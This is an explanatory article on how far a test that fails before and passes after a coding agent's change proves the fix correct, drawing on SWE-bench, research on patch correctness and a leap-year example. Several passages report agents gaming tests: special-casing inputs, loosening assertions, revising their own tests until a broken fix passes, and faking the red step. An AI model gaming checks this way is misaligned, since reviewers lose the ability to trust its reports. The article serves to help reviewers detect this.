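# Failing-then-passing tests as evidence that a coding agent's fix is correct

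## What a failing-then-passing test shows

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to read a software project, edit its files and run commands until it has finished a task. One of the most common tasks is fixing a bug. The usual evidence that the agent has fixed it is a test that failed before the agent's change and passes afterward. This evidence is useful but incomplete, because a test can start passing for reasons other than a fixed bug.

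An automated test is a short program that runs another program on a chosen input and compares the result with an answer the test's author wrote in advance. Programmers call this comparison an assertion. The test passes if the two answers match and fails if they differ or the program crashes. Because nobody has to check the output by hand, programmers can rerun all of a project's tests after every change.

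Suppose a calendar program contains this function:

```python
def days_in_february(year):
    if year % 4 == 0:      # 4 divides the year exactly
        return 29
    return 28
```

The function is wrong. In the Gregorian calendar a century year is a leap year only if 400 divides it, so February 1900 had 28 days, and the function returns 29. The project already has tests for 2023 and 2024, and both pass. A user reports the mistake, and someone writes a test to show it:

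```python
def test_february_1900():
    assert days_in_february(1900) == 28
```

A reproducing test should fail while the defect is there and pass once the defect is fixed. In this case, the test fails at first, then passes after the agent edits the project.

### Test first, then repair

The routine comes from test-driven development (TDD), which is older than coding agents. The programmer writes the test before the code, runs it to see it fail (the "red" step), and then works on the code until the test passes ("green"). Simon Willison recommends the same order for agents in *Red/green TDD*, and reports that the instruction to use red/green TDD is enough, because good models treat the phrase as shorthand for the full procedure. He insists on the red step because a test that nobody has seen fail might already have passed on the old code, in which case its passing now is no evidence that the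 new code works.

Researchers have also put the order into agents' instructions. *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair* (2026) compares two agents. One is told to write the reproducing test and confirm that it shows the bug before touching the code, and the other is told to repair the code first and write the test afterwards. Writing the test first may lead the agent to the root cause, while a finished fix makes it easier to see what the test should check.

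Coding agents left to themselves do not consistently reproduce a bug before editing the code. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 30-billion-parameter coding model did so 94.4% of the time on one well-known set of Python tasks, but only 7.1% of the time on another set that was much harder for it. A reviewer should therefore not assume that an agent saw the bug occur before fixing it. A survey, *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026), suggests asking of any work that claims to be test-first whether the tests existed before the code, whether they could run in the starting environment, and whether they failed because of the missing behaviour.

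### How a benchmark turns the sequence into a grade

Benchmarks grade agents with the same sequence, and much of the vocabulary comes from the best-known one, SWE-bench (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023). SWE-bench started from about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes on GitHub) in 12 popular Python projects. It kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved a reported issue and that changed the project's tests. For each one, it added only the new tests to the code as it stood before the change and ran them, then added the rest of the developers' change and ran the same tests again.

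A test that fails in the first of these runs and passes in the second is a fail-to-pass test. A test that passes in both is a pass-to-pass test, used to catch damage to behaviour that already worked. Jimenez and colleagues discarded every candidate task that had no fail-to-pass test, and 2,294 tasks remained after all the filters. The developers' own change is the reference fix, often called the gold patch. A test is labelled "fail-to-pass" based on its behaviour on the reference fix, before any agent has tried the task.

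The agent receives the issue text and the old code, and never sees the tests. To grade its work, the benchmark:

1. restores a clean copy of the old code and installs it;
2. adds the tests and the agent's change;
3. runs the tests and reads from the log which ones passed;
4. marks the task as resolved only if every fail-to-pass test and every pass-to-pass test passed.

A test missing from the log counts as a failure. In the current grading code, documented in SWE-bench's *Harness API*, a skipped fail-to-pass test also counts as a failure, but a skipped pass-to-pass test does not. Without the rule for fail-to-pass tests, a change that made all of them skip would get full marks.

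The median task has 51 pass-to-pass tests and one fail-to-pass test. Most of the tests therefore check that existing behaviour still works, and often only one checks whether the defect is fixed.

SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide* defines "resolved" as "The patch made the required tests pass." OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), which announced a subset of 500 tasks that software developers had screened for fairness, makes a stronger claim: "If the FAIL_TO_PASS tests pass, this means the edit solves the issue." That claim is an inference from the recorded test results. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) points out one way it can fail, which is that a model's code can pass the tests and still introduce bugs that they do not catch, so published scores may be too high.

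Researchers in automatic program repair encountered this problem before language models arrived. *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* (2020) recounts that early experiments simply counted the patches that passed every test, and that most such patches from three early tools turned out to be wrong. Researchers therefore distinguish plausible fixes from correct ones. A plausible fix passes all the tests used to judge it, whether or not it is correct. A correct fix makes the program behave as intended on all the inputs the defect concerns, without breaking anything else.

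It is hard to test a patch directly against what developers intended, so researchers usually need a substitute. *ComPass* (2026) counts a plausible patch as correct if it behaves the same way as the fix the developers intended. This is practical, though the developers' fix can contain a mistake, and some issues have more than one acceptable solution.

### What the inference assumes

The step from "the test went from fail to pass" to "the defect is repaired" needs four premises:

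1. The test failed the first time because of the defect.
2. The same test ran both times.
3. The change to the code caused the pass.
4. The test stands for the whole of the intended behaviour.

A test can fail for reasons unrelated to the defect, such as a missing library or a misspelt function name. If an agent adds the library or corrects the spelling, the test passes but the defect remains.

A test with the same name is the same test only if its input, its assertion, and any helper files and settings it relies on are also unchanged. If the agent can edit these, the two results may not be comparable.

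A test can start passing for reasons other than the agent's change, even when nobody has edited the test. The result may depend on timing or random numbers, or a package that the program uses may have changed between the two runs. The direct check is to remove the agent's change and see whether the test fails again. Mohsin and colleagues built a search procedure that runs each reproducing test on the repaired code and on the same code with the repair reverted, and gives no credit for a test that passes on both. The procedure resolved 52.8% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, against 46.8% for a control that made eight attempts at each, and took about half as many steps. It also varied where and how the agent edited the code, so the reversal check may not account for the whole gain.

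If the test failed for the right reason, stayed the same and passed because of the change, the result shows only that the program used to misbehave on the test's input and that the change made it do what the test requires on that input. Any conclusion about other inputs depends on how well the test represents the intended behaviour.

A test can be rated highly and still cover little of the behaviour that a fix should correct. In one task that OpenAI presents as a good example, a function called `kernS` in SymPy, a Python library for algebra, crashed on the expression `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The fail-to-pass test gives `kernS` that same expression and checks the answer. The reviewer gave the test the best possible mark and wrote that it would cover all possible solutions. The reviewer was right on the question reviewers were asked, which was whether the tests would reject valid solutions. The test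 could still accept an invalid one, because code that recognised only this expression and returned the right answer for it would pass.

Another SymPy bug shows that tests can look alike in the red step and differ greatly in value. The library's printer left out the brackets around denominators of a certain form, which changed the meaning of the formula. The reference fix widens a faulty check at the root of the problem. A plausible but wrong fix leaves the check alone and simplifies the expression first, so that the troublesome pattern does not reach it. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) sets three reproducing tests against these two fixes:

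| What the test checks | On the buggy code | On the reference fix | On the wrong fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact printed output, on two inputs | fails | passes | fails |
| That the output differs from the known bad output | fails | passes | passes |
| That the output equals the simplified form | fails | fails | passes |

The first run alone gives no way to choose between the three tests. But a pass on the exact-output test is good evidence that the fix is correct, a pass on the "differs from the bad output" test cannot distinguish between the two fixes, and a pass on the simplified-form test favours the wrong fix.

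### Four changes with the same result

The leap-year function is small enough to check completely. Here are four changes an agent might submit, with the number of years each gets wrong out of the 800 from 1600 to 2399 (two full calendar cycles).

| Change | Test for 1900 | Tests for 2023 and 2024 | Years wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full rule: 4 divides the year, and 100 does not unless 400 does | fail, then pass | pass | 0 |
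| No century year is a leap year | fail, then pass | pass | 2 (1600, 2000) |
| A special branch that returns 28 for 1900 | fail, then pass | pass | 5 (1700, 1800, 2100, 2200, 2300) |
| Code unchanged; the test now accepts 28 or 29 | fail, then pass | pass | 6 (the same five, and 1900) |

The test results are identical in every row. Only the full rule is a correct fix.

"No century year is a leap year" looks like an honest mistake by someone who half remembers the rule. The branch for 1900 is special-casing, which is code that gives the expected answer only for the inputs the test uses. Special-casing and loosening the test are both forms of test gaming, which means getting a test to pass without repairing the defect. Loosening the test violates the premise that the same test ran twice. The other two wrong changes leave the test as it was, and they pass because it checks only one year.

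Of the incorrect changes in the table, the honest mistake gets the fewest years wrong, but it is the only change that makes anything worse. The old function gave the correct answer for February 2000, and the new one is a day short. For a program that mostly handles recent dates, that is probably a worse bug than the one the user reported. The existing tests miss it because they cover only 2023 and 2024.

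Two more tests would separate the full rule from the other three changes. A test that February 2000 has 29 days is a pass-to-pass test, because both the original function and the full rule pass it. The "no century year" change fails it. A test that February 2100 has 28 days is a second fail-to-pass test. Both the branch for 1900 and the unchanged code fail it, provided that the agent cannot loosen this test too. However, the three century tests don't check the years in between. A function with special branches for 1900 and 2100 would pass all three and still be wrong about four years.

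The test for 1900 still has value. The original function is wrong on only six of the 800 years, so a test of a year picked at random would expose the defect less than one time in a hundred. The user had reported a failure on one of those six years.

### From a pass to a probability

A pass cannot prove a fix correct if wrong fixes can pass too. It can still make correctness more likely, and Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the amount. The rule is simplest in odds, meaning the probability that the fix is correct divided by the probability that it is not:

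**odds after the pass = odds before × (chance that a correct fix passes ÷ chance that a wrong fix passes)**

In a made-up example, a reviewer thinks the agent's fix has a 60% chance of being correct before running the test. A correct fix has a 95% chance of passing, because the test itself may be faulty, and a wrong fix has a 20% chance. Of 100 such fixes, 60 are correct and 57 of those pass, while 40 are wrong and 8 of those pass. So 57 of the 65 passing fixes are correct, and a pass raises the probability that the fix is correct from 60% to about 88%.

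If the agent games the test so that a wrong fix passes with probability 0.8 (again an invented figure), 32 of the 40 wrong fixes pass. The same pass now raises the reviewer's probability that the fix is correct only from 0.60 to 57/89, or about 0.64. The four leap-year changes are the extreme case. Every wrong change passes, as does the correct one, so the ratio is 1 and a pass gives no evidence about which change is correct.

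A reviewer should therefore try to improve the ratio, and most of the room for improvement is in lowering the chance that a wrong fix passes. Locking the tests so that the agent cannot edit them lowers that chance. Seeing the test fail before the fix (the red step) also helps, because it shows that the test rejects at least one wrong program, the original.

Silva and Perera (2026), in *BACE*, use this arithmetic in a system that writes programs and tests together, treating each test result as noisy evidence. In their model, correct code always passes a valid test. Correct code can also pass a broken test, and wrong code can pass a valid or a broken one, each with its own probability. The made-up figures above fit this model if the test has a 0.95 chance of being valid, correct code never passes a broken test, and wrong code passes either kind one time in five. Silva and Perera trust the worked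 examples in the problem statement almost completely, and tests generated by a model far less. A similar distinction seems sensible for repairs, with more trust in a reproducing test that copies its input and expected answer from the user's report than in one whose expected answer the agent supplied.

The two chances have been measured in at least one setting. Mohsin and colleagues had a model write tests and ran them on a fixed collection of fixes already labelled correct or wrong. Before training, the model's tests accepted 68% of the correct fixes and 30% of the wrong ones. After the model was trained on how well its tests caught wrong fixes, the figures were 80% and 12.6%. One cause is that the median test contained no assertions before training and 11 afterwards, and a test that asserts nothing cannot reject a wrong answer. The labels came from the benchmark's own tests, so "correct"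 here means only that a fix passed those tests.

Putting these numbers into the formula shows how much also depends on the starting point:

| Source of the two chances | Ratio | Probability after a pass, starting from 0.6 | Starting from 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made up, no gaming | 4.75 | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| Made up, with gaming | 1.19 | 0.64 | 0.12 |
| Mohsin and colleagues, before training | 2.27 | 0.77 | 0.20 |
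| Mohsin and colleagues, after training | 6.35 | 0.90 | 0.41 |

The right-hand column applies to someone choosing among many attempts to fix a hard bug, most of them wrong. Even with the trained model's tests, a fix that passes is more likely to be wrong than right. Mohsin and colleagues report a similar result, with only 41.7% of the fixes that passed the trained model's tests being correct.

Several tests can give stronger evidence than one because their ratios multiply, but only if the tests err independently. In *CVeDRL*, Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026) calculate how reliable test assertions must be when a system picks the program that passes the most test suites. As the number of independent suites grows, the required reliability falls towards 1 ÷ (1 + c), where c is the share of the program's branches that the tests exercise. With full coverage and many suites, assertions would need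 to be right only slightly more than half the time.

When the same agent writes both the test and the fix, their errors are unlikely to be independent. In *Beyond Fail-to-Pass*, an agent wrote the fix and the reproducing test in the same run, and both were wrong in 19.9% of tasks, compared with the 10.6% expected if the errors were independent. An agent that misreads the bug report tends to make the same mistake in both, so the test passes even though the fix is wrong.

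## Checking that the test fails because of the defect

A failing test is evidence of a defect only if the defect made it fail. A reviewer can check this in four steps:

1. Before the fix, read the failure message. It should come from the test's assertion, or from the crash that the user reported, and not from an earlier error that stopped the test from running properly.
2. Compare the message with the bug report. The input and the wrong output should match, and the expected answer should have some basis other than the agent's own reading.
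3. Run the test several more times on the unchanged code, to see whether it fails every time.
4. After the fix, undo the code change but keep the test, and run it again. It should fail with the same message as before.

The first two steps help check that the defect caused the first failure. Repeating the run guards against a failure or pass that happened by chance. Undoing the fix checks that the code change caused the pass. It also helps check that the same test ran both times, because it runs the final version of the test on the old code. If the agent loosened the test along the way, the old code will probably pass it. None of the four steps shows whether the test covers all the intended behaviour.

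For the leap-year function, the Python testing tool pytest reports the right failure like this:

```
E   assert 29 == 28
E    +  where 29 = days_in_february(1900)
```

### Failures for the wrong reason

Suppose the function is in a file called `months.py`, but the agent's test looks for it in `dates.py`:

```python
from dates import days_in_february

def test_february_1900():
    assert days_in_february(1900) == 28
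```

The test fails with `ModuleNotFoundError: No module named 'dates'`. It never called the function, so the failure is no evidence about February 1900. If the agent then creates `dates.py` with a correct function in it, the test passes, but the calendar program still uses the faulty function in `months.py`. The mistake shows only in the error message, because deleting `dates.py` makes the test fail again, just as undoing a real fix would.

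Filippelli, Taherkhani and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Failing Bug Reproduction Tests on SWT-Bench*, counted false starts of this kind. SWT-Bench takes issues from SWE-bench and asks for a reproducing test instead of a fix. Two tools, each running on GPT-4o-mini and on GPT-5-mini, wrote 994 tests, of which 435 did not work:

| What went wrong | Tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An error in the environment before the test ran | 120 | the installed pytest did not recognise a command-line option |
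| A wrong call to a library | 101 | the test used a database table that it had not created |
| Steps that do not trigger the bug | 65 | the test intercepted a drawing function and never checked the drawn picture |
| A wrong assertion | 58 | the test accepted only an empty list, though other answers were valid |
| A wrong input or a faulty stand-in object | 35 | the stand-in did not behave like Python's own input and output |
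| Other | 56 | the test demanded the right values in the wrong order |

The database example shows why a reviewer has to read the error message closely. The user had reported that Django, a web framework, crashed while loading data into tables with certain names. The test crashed too, but only because its table did not exist, so a reviewer who checked only for a crash would have accepted the test.

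Better models write fewer faulty tests. With OpenHands, a general-purpose agent, the share of faulty tests fell from 92% with GPT-4o-mini to 39% with GPT-5-mini, and both of these models are small.

The other tool, AssertFlip, had an environment error in 5 of its 334 tests, against 115 of 660 for OpenHands. It first writes a test that passes on the buggy code, then reverses the assertion. For the leap-year function, that means asserting that February 1900 has 29 days, checking that the test passes, and changing 29 to 28. The test has just run to the end, so a missing file or a bad import is unlikely to explain the new failure. A reviewer can do the same by hand in a minute. But AssertFlip produced about half as many tests as OpenHands, so some of its advantage may come from producing no tests for the harder issues.

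Simple environment errors can make a test fail. *Echo* (2026), which describes another test-writing system, reports tests that imported pytest where it was not installed, and a Django test that failed on an import because Python could not determine the file's package. Network access and computing resources can also affect the result, according to research cited in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026). Running a neighbouring test that normally passes is a useful control. If it also fails, the environment is the more likely cause.

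A wrong expected value is harder to spot, because the failure comes from an assertion, as it should. In one case from *Multi-SWT-Bench* (2026), an agent reused a helper function from a Java project's existing tests. The helper checked for a particular error message that the bug report did not require, so the test still failed after the developers' fix. *Understanding Bug-Reproducing Tests* (2026) found a related mistake by human developers, some of whom had pasted the user's example into a test without adding an assertion. A test like that would never fail for the leap-year function.

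### Reports of defects that no longer exist

A bug report may describe a defect that someone has already repaired. If so, a correct reproducing test passes on its first run, and a test that fails must be failing for another reason. In either case, the agent should leave the code alone.

*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents change code that has already been fixed. Its benchmark, FixedBench, has 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks with the reference fix applied. Agents could add tests or documentation, but any other change to the code counted as a failure. The five models, all from early 2026 or before, made needless changes in 35% to 65% of cases, even though they had access to the project's history, with the fix as its latest entry.

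The wording of the instructions mattered a great deal. These are the shares of tasks in which two of the models correctly left the code alone:

| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The issue text only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the issue | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the issue, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the issue; if it is absent, report that and change nothing | 80.5% | 88.5% |

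Telling an agent to reproduce the bug first did not help by itself. Sonnet recognised that the bug was gone about equally often under the last two instructions (79.5% and 81.0% of runs), but under the first of those two it often edited the code anyway. It apparently needed to be told that making no change was acceptable.

Permission to abstain also made agents more likely to leave faulty code alone. Gloaguen and colleagues gave the agents 150 tasks in which a weaker model had left an incorrect fix, so the code still needed work. GPT-5.4 mini wrongly left the code alone in 77.3% of these tasks when given only the issue text, and in 93.6% when permitted to abstain. For Sonnet, the rate rose from 70.7% to 81.3%. One likely reason is that a test that reproduces only part of the problem passes on a partial fix. When an agent reports that it cannot reproduce a bug, a reviewer should therefore ask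 for the test and run it on the version the user had, because a test that passes there too does not reproduce the bug.

### Tests that run a stand-in

Tests often replace part of a program with a simple substitute called a mock, such as a fake web service that always gives the same reply. Mocks make tests fast and repeatable, but a mock can also replace the code that contains the defect. For example, a test of the calendar's printed page might swap `days_in_february` for a mock that always returns 28. The page then looks right for February 1900 whatever the real function does.

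That test would pass on the old code, so running it before the fix exposes it. A test is more deceptive if it fails at first because its mock is faulty and passes once the agent corrects the mock. Undoing the fix to the real code while keeping the corrected mock exposes this kind of test, because it still passes. Mohsin and colleagues' search procedure also checks whether the test executes the changed lines.

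Agents use mocks somewhat more than people do. In *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, Hora and Robbes (2026) examined about 1.25 million commits (saved sets of changes), including 48,563 by agents, made in 2,168 projects in 2025. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of those by agents added a mock, compared with 26% of the rest. Part of that gap reflects which projects use agents. Within the 179 projects where agents were most active, the median shares were 36% and 28%, a small effect, and in 282 projects with less agent activity the difference was negligible. Hora and Robbes detected mocks by looking for names containing words such as "mock", "stub" or "fake", and did not judge whether a mock was appropriate. The figures are therefore a reason to check an agent's test for mocks, but they don't measure how many tests with mocks are worthless.

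### Unreliable tests

A test that sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code is called flaky. *AgentAssay* (2026) cites research in which flaky tests accounted for 2–16% of test failures in large projects. Agents' tests may be flaky more often than people's. In *Beyond Test Presence*, Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues (2026) searched Python test files for code that often causes flakiness, such as fixed waits, random numbers and file access. They found 0.41 instances per file in agents' tests and 0.30 in people's. Such code is only a warning sign, since many tests that open a file are reliable.

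Suppose a test fails 30% of the time whatever the code does. The chance that it fails once before the fix and passes once afterwards is 0.3 × 0.7, or 21%. A worthless change would then appear to work about one time in five. The chance of five failures followed by five passes is 0.3⁵ × 0.7⁵, or about 0.04%. More generally, if the test fails with probability p, the chance of n failures followed by n passes is (p(1 − p))ⁿ, which is highest when p is one half:

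| Runs before and after the fix | Fails 5% of the time | Fails 30% | Fails 50% (worst case) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 4.8% | 21% | 25% |
| 2 and 2 | 0.2% | 4.4% | 6.3% |
| 3 and 3 | 0.01% | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| 5 and 5 | below 0.001% | 0.04% | 0.1% |

So three runs on each side are enough to keep the risk below 2%, without knowing how flaky the test is.

The calculation holds only if the reviewer chooses the number of runs in advance and the runs are independent. An agent that keeps editing and rerunning until the test passes will soon succeed by luck, since a test that fails 30% of the time has a 97% chance of passing at least once in three reruns. The runs may also not be independent. If a server is down for an hour, the test may fail five times in a row and then pass five times once the server is back. Alternating between the old and the new code is safer, because an outage is unlikely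 to start and end just as the code is switched. A short version of this is to run the test without the fix, with it, and then without it again. A test that fails 30% of the time has a 6.3% chance of producing the sequence fail, pass, fail by luck.

Sometimes the defect itself is intermittent, for example when two parts of a program occasionally act in the wrong order. A sound test might then fail in only 30% of runs on the old code, so most of the evidence for the fix has to come from repeated passes afterward. At that failure rate, five passes in a row would happen 17% of the time even if the fix did nothing, and it takes nine to bring that chance below 5%.

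### When one agent writes both the test and the fix

All of these checks can succeed even when the agent has misunderstood the bug report. Suppose it takes the report about 1900 to mean that no century year is a leap year, and tests February 2000. The test fails on every run with the same message as before, `assert 29 == 28`. The agent's fix makes the test pass, and undoing the fix makes it fail again. But 2000 was a leap year, so the old code handled it correctly and the fix introduced a bug. Only comparing the expected answer with the calendar would reveal this.

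*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) calls this a common-mode failure, the engineering term for two safeguards failing together from the same cause. Giving the test to a second agent helps only if that agent does not adopt the first agent's interpretation, which it may pick up from the code, the explanation or the earlier tests.

*Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair* gives an idea of how much an agent's own test is worth. Researchers at Google took 120 bugs that people had reported inside the company and ran an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro 20 times on each. Besides the test-first and fix-first instructions, they tried leaving the order to the agent. Each bug also had a hidden test from the developer who had fixed it. The table gives the share of patches that passed the hidden test:

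| Patches counted | Any order | Test first | Fix first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patches | 18% | 17% | 18% |
| The agent's own test failed on the old code and passed on its fix | 44% | 48% | 43% |
| The same, and a model judged that the failure matched the report | 45% | 50% | 45% |
| The agent's own test failed on the old code and passed on the developer's fix | 77% | 70% | 82% |

In the odds formula, a failing-then-passing test from the agent multiplied the odds of a good fix by roughly 3.4 to 4.5. That is useful evidence, but in every condition at least half of the fixes with such a test still failed the hidden test. Having a model check the reason for the failure added only one or two percentage points. This small gain makes sense because a test with a broken import usually keeps failing after the fix, so it never reaches the second row. The much larger jump to the last row suggests that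 the main remaining problem is tests that expect the wrong behaviour. Nobody can apply that last filter in real work, because the developer's fix does not exist yet.

The Google researchers also read a sample of the failed runs. In some, the agent had revised its test until a broken fix passed, and in others it had abandoned a correct fix after an unrelated or flaky error. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) treats an assertion revised to suit a candidate fix as different evidence from one settled beforehand. It is therefore worth checking whether the agent edited its test after starting on the fix.

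Newer models still write tests that reject correct fixes or accept wrong ones. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked agents for tests on 619 issues, after removing those that a panel of models found easy. Claude Opus 5's tests failed on the old code and passed on the reference fix in 68% of tasks, and GPT-5.6-sol's in 59%. Lu and colleagues then ran the tests on more than 80,000 other fixes, which they had labelled as correct or wrong using the official tests. GPT-5.6-sol's tests rejected 89% of the wrong fixes but accepted only 50% of the correct ones. They classified every fix correctly in just 9.2% of tasks, the best result of any model, although this is a strict standard with some 130 fixes per task.

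Having a different model write the tests may not make them better. *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied repairs to programs whose behaviour had changed after an update to Python, Node.js or SQLite. In one experiment, nine wrong programs passed the tests that the model had written for its own repairs, and one extra input, which the researchers took from the update's release notes, exposed eight of them. But a model's tests for its own repairs were no worse than its tests for another model's, and the test writer's capability seemed to matter more. That comparison covered only 21 tasks, and the expected answers came from running the old program, so a tester's misreading could affect its choice of inputs but not the expected answers. It leaves open whether a second model would help where the tester must also decide the right answer.

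### Should an agent work test-first on its own?

The best argument for writing the test first is that a reproduction can point the agent to the right part of the program. *ExecCritic* (2026) describes a bug in Sphinx, a tool that builds documentation, where the agent first edited an unrelated parser. A test written beforehand and left unchanged still showed the same garbled output, and the agent moved to the file that was at fault. Its final fix passed the official tests but still contained the useless first edit. The Google figures also slightly favour writing the test first. Among fixes that had a failing-then-passing test, 48% turned out well when the test was written first, compared with 43% when the fix was written first.

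There is little evidence, however, that writing tests makes agents fix more bugs. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng et al., 2026) compared six models on SWE-bench Verified. Claude Opus 4.5 resolved 74.4% of tasks and wrote new tests in 83%, while GPT-5.2 resolved 71.8% and wrote new tests in only 0.6%. Because the models differ in many other ways, the researchers also changed the instructions. When urged to write tests, GPT-5.2 added them in 64% of the tasks where it had written none, but it still resolved 359 of the 500 tasks, the same number as before. When told not to write tests, Kimi K2 Thinking resolved 304 tasks instead of 317, a difference that could be due to chance, and had 49% less text to process.

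Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about 25 print statements and only about five assertions per task, so it was mostly using these "tests" to see what the program did. Many of them were not tests in the sense used here. The experiment therefore shows little about how useful a proper reproducing test is to someone who has to judge the fix afterwards.

*TDD inside the agent loop*, an article in a series by technologists at the consultancy Thoughtworks, is more sceptical about the red step itself. In its experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote small programs with and without test-driven development, and Claude Opus 4.8 compared the results without knowing which was which. The test-driven versions were slightly worse overall and used at least three times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). In some runs the agent skipped or faked the red step, and in one the tests computed the "expected"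 answer by running the code they were meant to check. The sample was tiny and the tasks were new programs, not repairs, so the ranking deserves little weight. The article makes a stronger argument that when only the agent confirms that its test failed, nobody has established why it failed.

On this evidence, a team has reason to ask for a reproducing test even if it doesn't make the agent better at repair, because a fix that comes with one is more likely to be right. The article also describes a workflow that addresses its own objection. The agent writes the failing test and stops, and it starts on the fix only after a person has checked that the test covers the wanted behaviour. For a typical bug, the person has to read one failure message and one expected answer.

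## Fixes that pass the test and are still wrong

A reviewer who has made the checks described so far has good reason to think that the defect caused the first failure and that the agent's change caused the pass. The fix can still be wrong if the test is weak, meaning that some incorrect fix can pass it. This takes no cheating by the agent. A fix made in good faith can get past a weak test in three ways:

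- It removes the symptom and leaves the cause. The error in the bug report goes away, but the faulty calculation behind it is still there.
- It covers only part of the input range. The user's example works, and related inputs still fail.
- It breaks behaviour that no test covers. The leap-year change that made no century year a leap year did this to February 2000.

A bug in seaborn, a Python library for drawing charts, shows how a fix can pass its test but handle only some of the inputs it should. The function `PolyFit` fits a curve to pairs of x and y values, and the fix was meant to make it handle missing values. The developers' fix drops every row in which either value is missing, but their test only removes x and y from the same rows. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent's fix that removed missing values from x and y separately, then raised an error if the two lists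 had different lengths. This fix passes the test because the lists stay the same length, but it raises an error when only an x value is missing.

The agent's fix has a worse failure that gives no error. Suppose the rows are (1, 1), (missing, 4), (3, missing) and (4, 16). Removing the missing values from x and y separately leaves the x values 1, 3 and 4 and the y values 1, 4 and 16. The lengths match, so the function fits its curve through the point (3, 4), which is not in the data.

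Many agents can leave out the same step. Django passes a database password to another program through an environment variable, which has to be text. The developers' fix for one issue converts the password to text first. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports 25 agent fixes that left out the conversion but passed because the test's only password, "secret", was already text. With these fixes, a password stored as a number would cause an error.

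### A check switched off instead of repaired

SymPy refuses to create a point with imaginary coordinates, such as (i, 1). A user reported that it also refused the ordinary point (1, 2) when evaluation was off, a mode in which SymPy keeps formulas as written instead of working them out. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, trace the error to this check, slightly simplified here:

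```python
if any(im(c) for c in coords):
    raise ValueError("Imaginary coordinates are not permitted.")
```

The function `im` returns the imaginary part of a number. Normally `im(1)` is 0, which Python treats as false, so the check accepts the point. With evaluation off, SymPy leaves `im(1)` as an unevaluated formula, which Python treats as true, so the check rejects every numerical point.

An agent called CodeStory made the check run only when evaluation is on:

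```python
if evaluate and any(im(c) for c in coords):
```

The reference fix keeps the check in both modes and asks explicitly whether the imaginary part is something other than zero:

```python
if any(im(c).is_zero is False for c in coords):
```

The three versions behave as follows:

| Point | Evaluation | Buggy code | Agent's fix | Reference fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | on | accepts | accepts | accepts |
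| (i, 1) | on | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| (1, 2) | off | rejects (the reported bug) | accepts | accepts |
| (i, 1) | off | rejects | accepts (a new bug) | rejects |

The benchmark's tests do not cover an imaginary point with evaluation off, so both fixes pass. The buggy code rejected that point, but only because it rejected everything. A test that checks for the rejection would therefore be a pass-to-pass test, and someone trying to reproduce the user's report would have no reason to write it.

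The agent's fix does what the user asked and looks careful. A reviewer can catch this kind of mistake by looking in the change for any check that was deleted or is now skipped under some new condition, and asking whether there is an input that the check should still reject.

### The same problem in older repair tools

Before language models, many repair tools were "generate-and-validate" systems, which made many small edits to a program and kept any that passed all the tests. GenProg, one of the best known, only deleted code or copied it from elsewhere in the same program.

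Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, re-examined the published results of three such tools:

| Tool | Bugs reported as fixed | Patches examined | Plausible | Correct | Bugs with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 414 | 110 | 5 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 120 | 44 | 4 | 2 |
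| AE | 54 of 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 | 3 |

The first big drop, from patches examined to plausible patches, came from faults in the test setup. In libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program finished without reporting an error, not that the image was correct. For bugs in PHP, the patched copy of PHP also ran the script that decided whether the tests passed, so a bad patch could corrupt its own test results.

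The second drop came from weak tests. Only 12 of the 181 plausible patches were correct, and 163 of the 181 were equivalent to deleting some code or leaving a function early. Qi and colleagues explain that often only one test uses the feature containing the bug, so removing the feature removes the failure. They then built a tool, Kali, that could only remove functionality. It found correct patches for 3 bugs and plausible ones for 27, at least as many as any of the other three tools.

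Some of these patches had the same flaw as the SymPy fix. In libtiff, the tools removed a faulty check meant to catch oversized numbers. This brought back an old security hole that let an attacker run code on the user's machine.

Stronger tests did not make GenProg produce correct fixes. When Qi and colleagues added tests that exposed its wrong patches and ran it again, it produced 13 new patches, all wrong. After they added tests for those too, it produced none. Better tests can reject wrong fixes, but they can't help a tool that is unable to construct the right one. The order in which a tool tries edits also matters. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* cites work by Long and Rinard on two later tools, for which wrong patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. With that ratio, a tool that stops at the first passing edit will usually stop at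 a wrong one.

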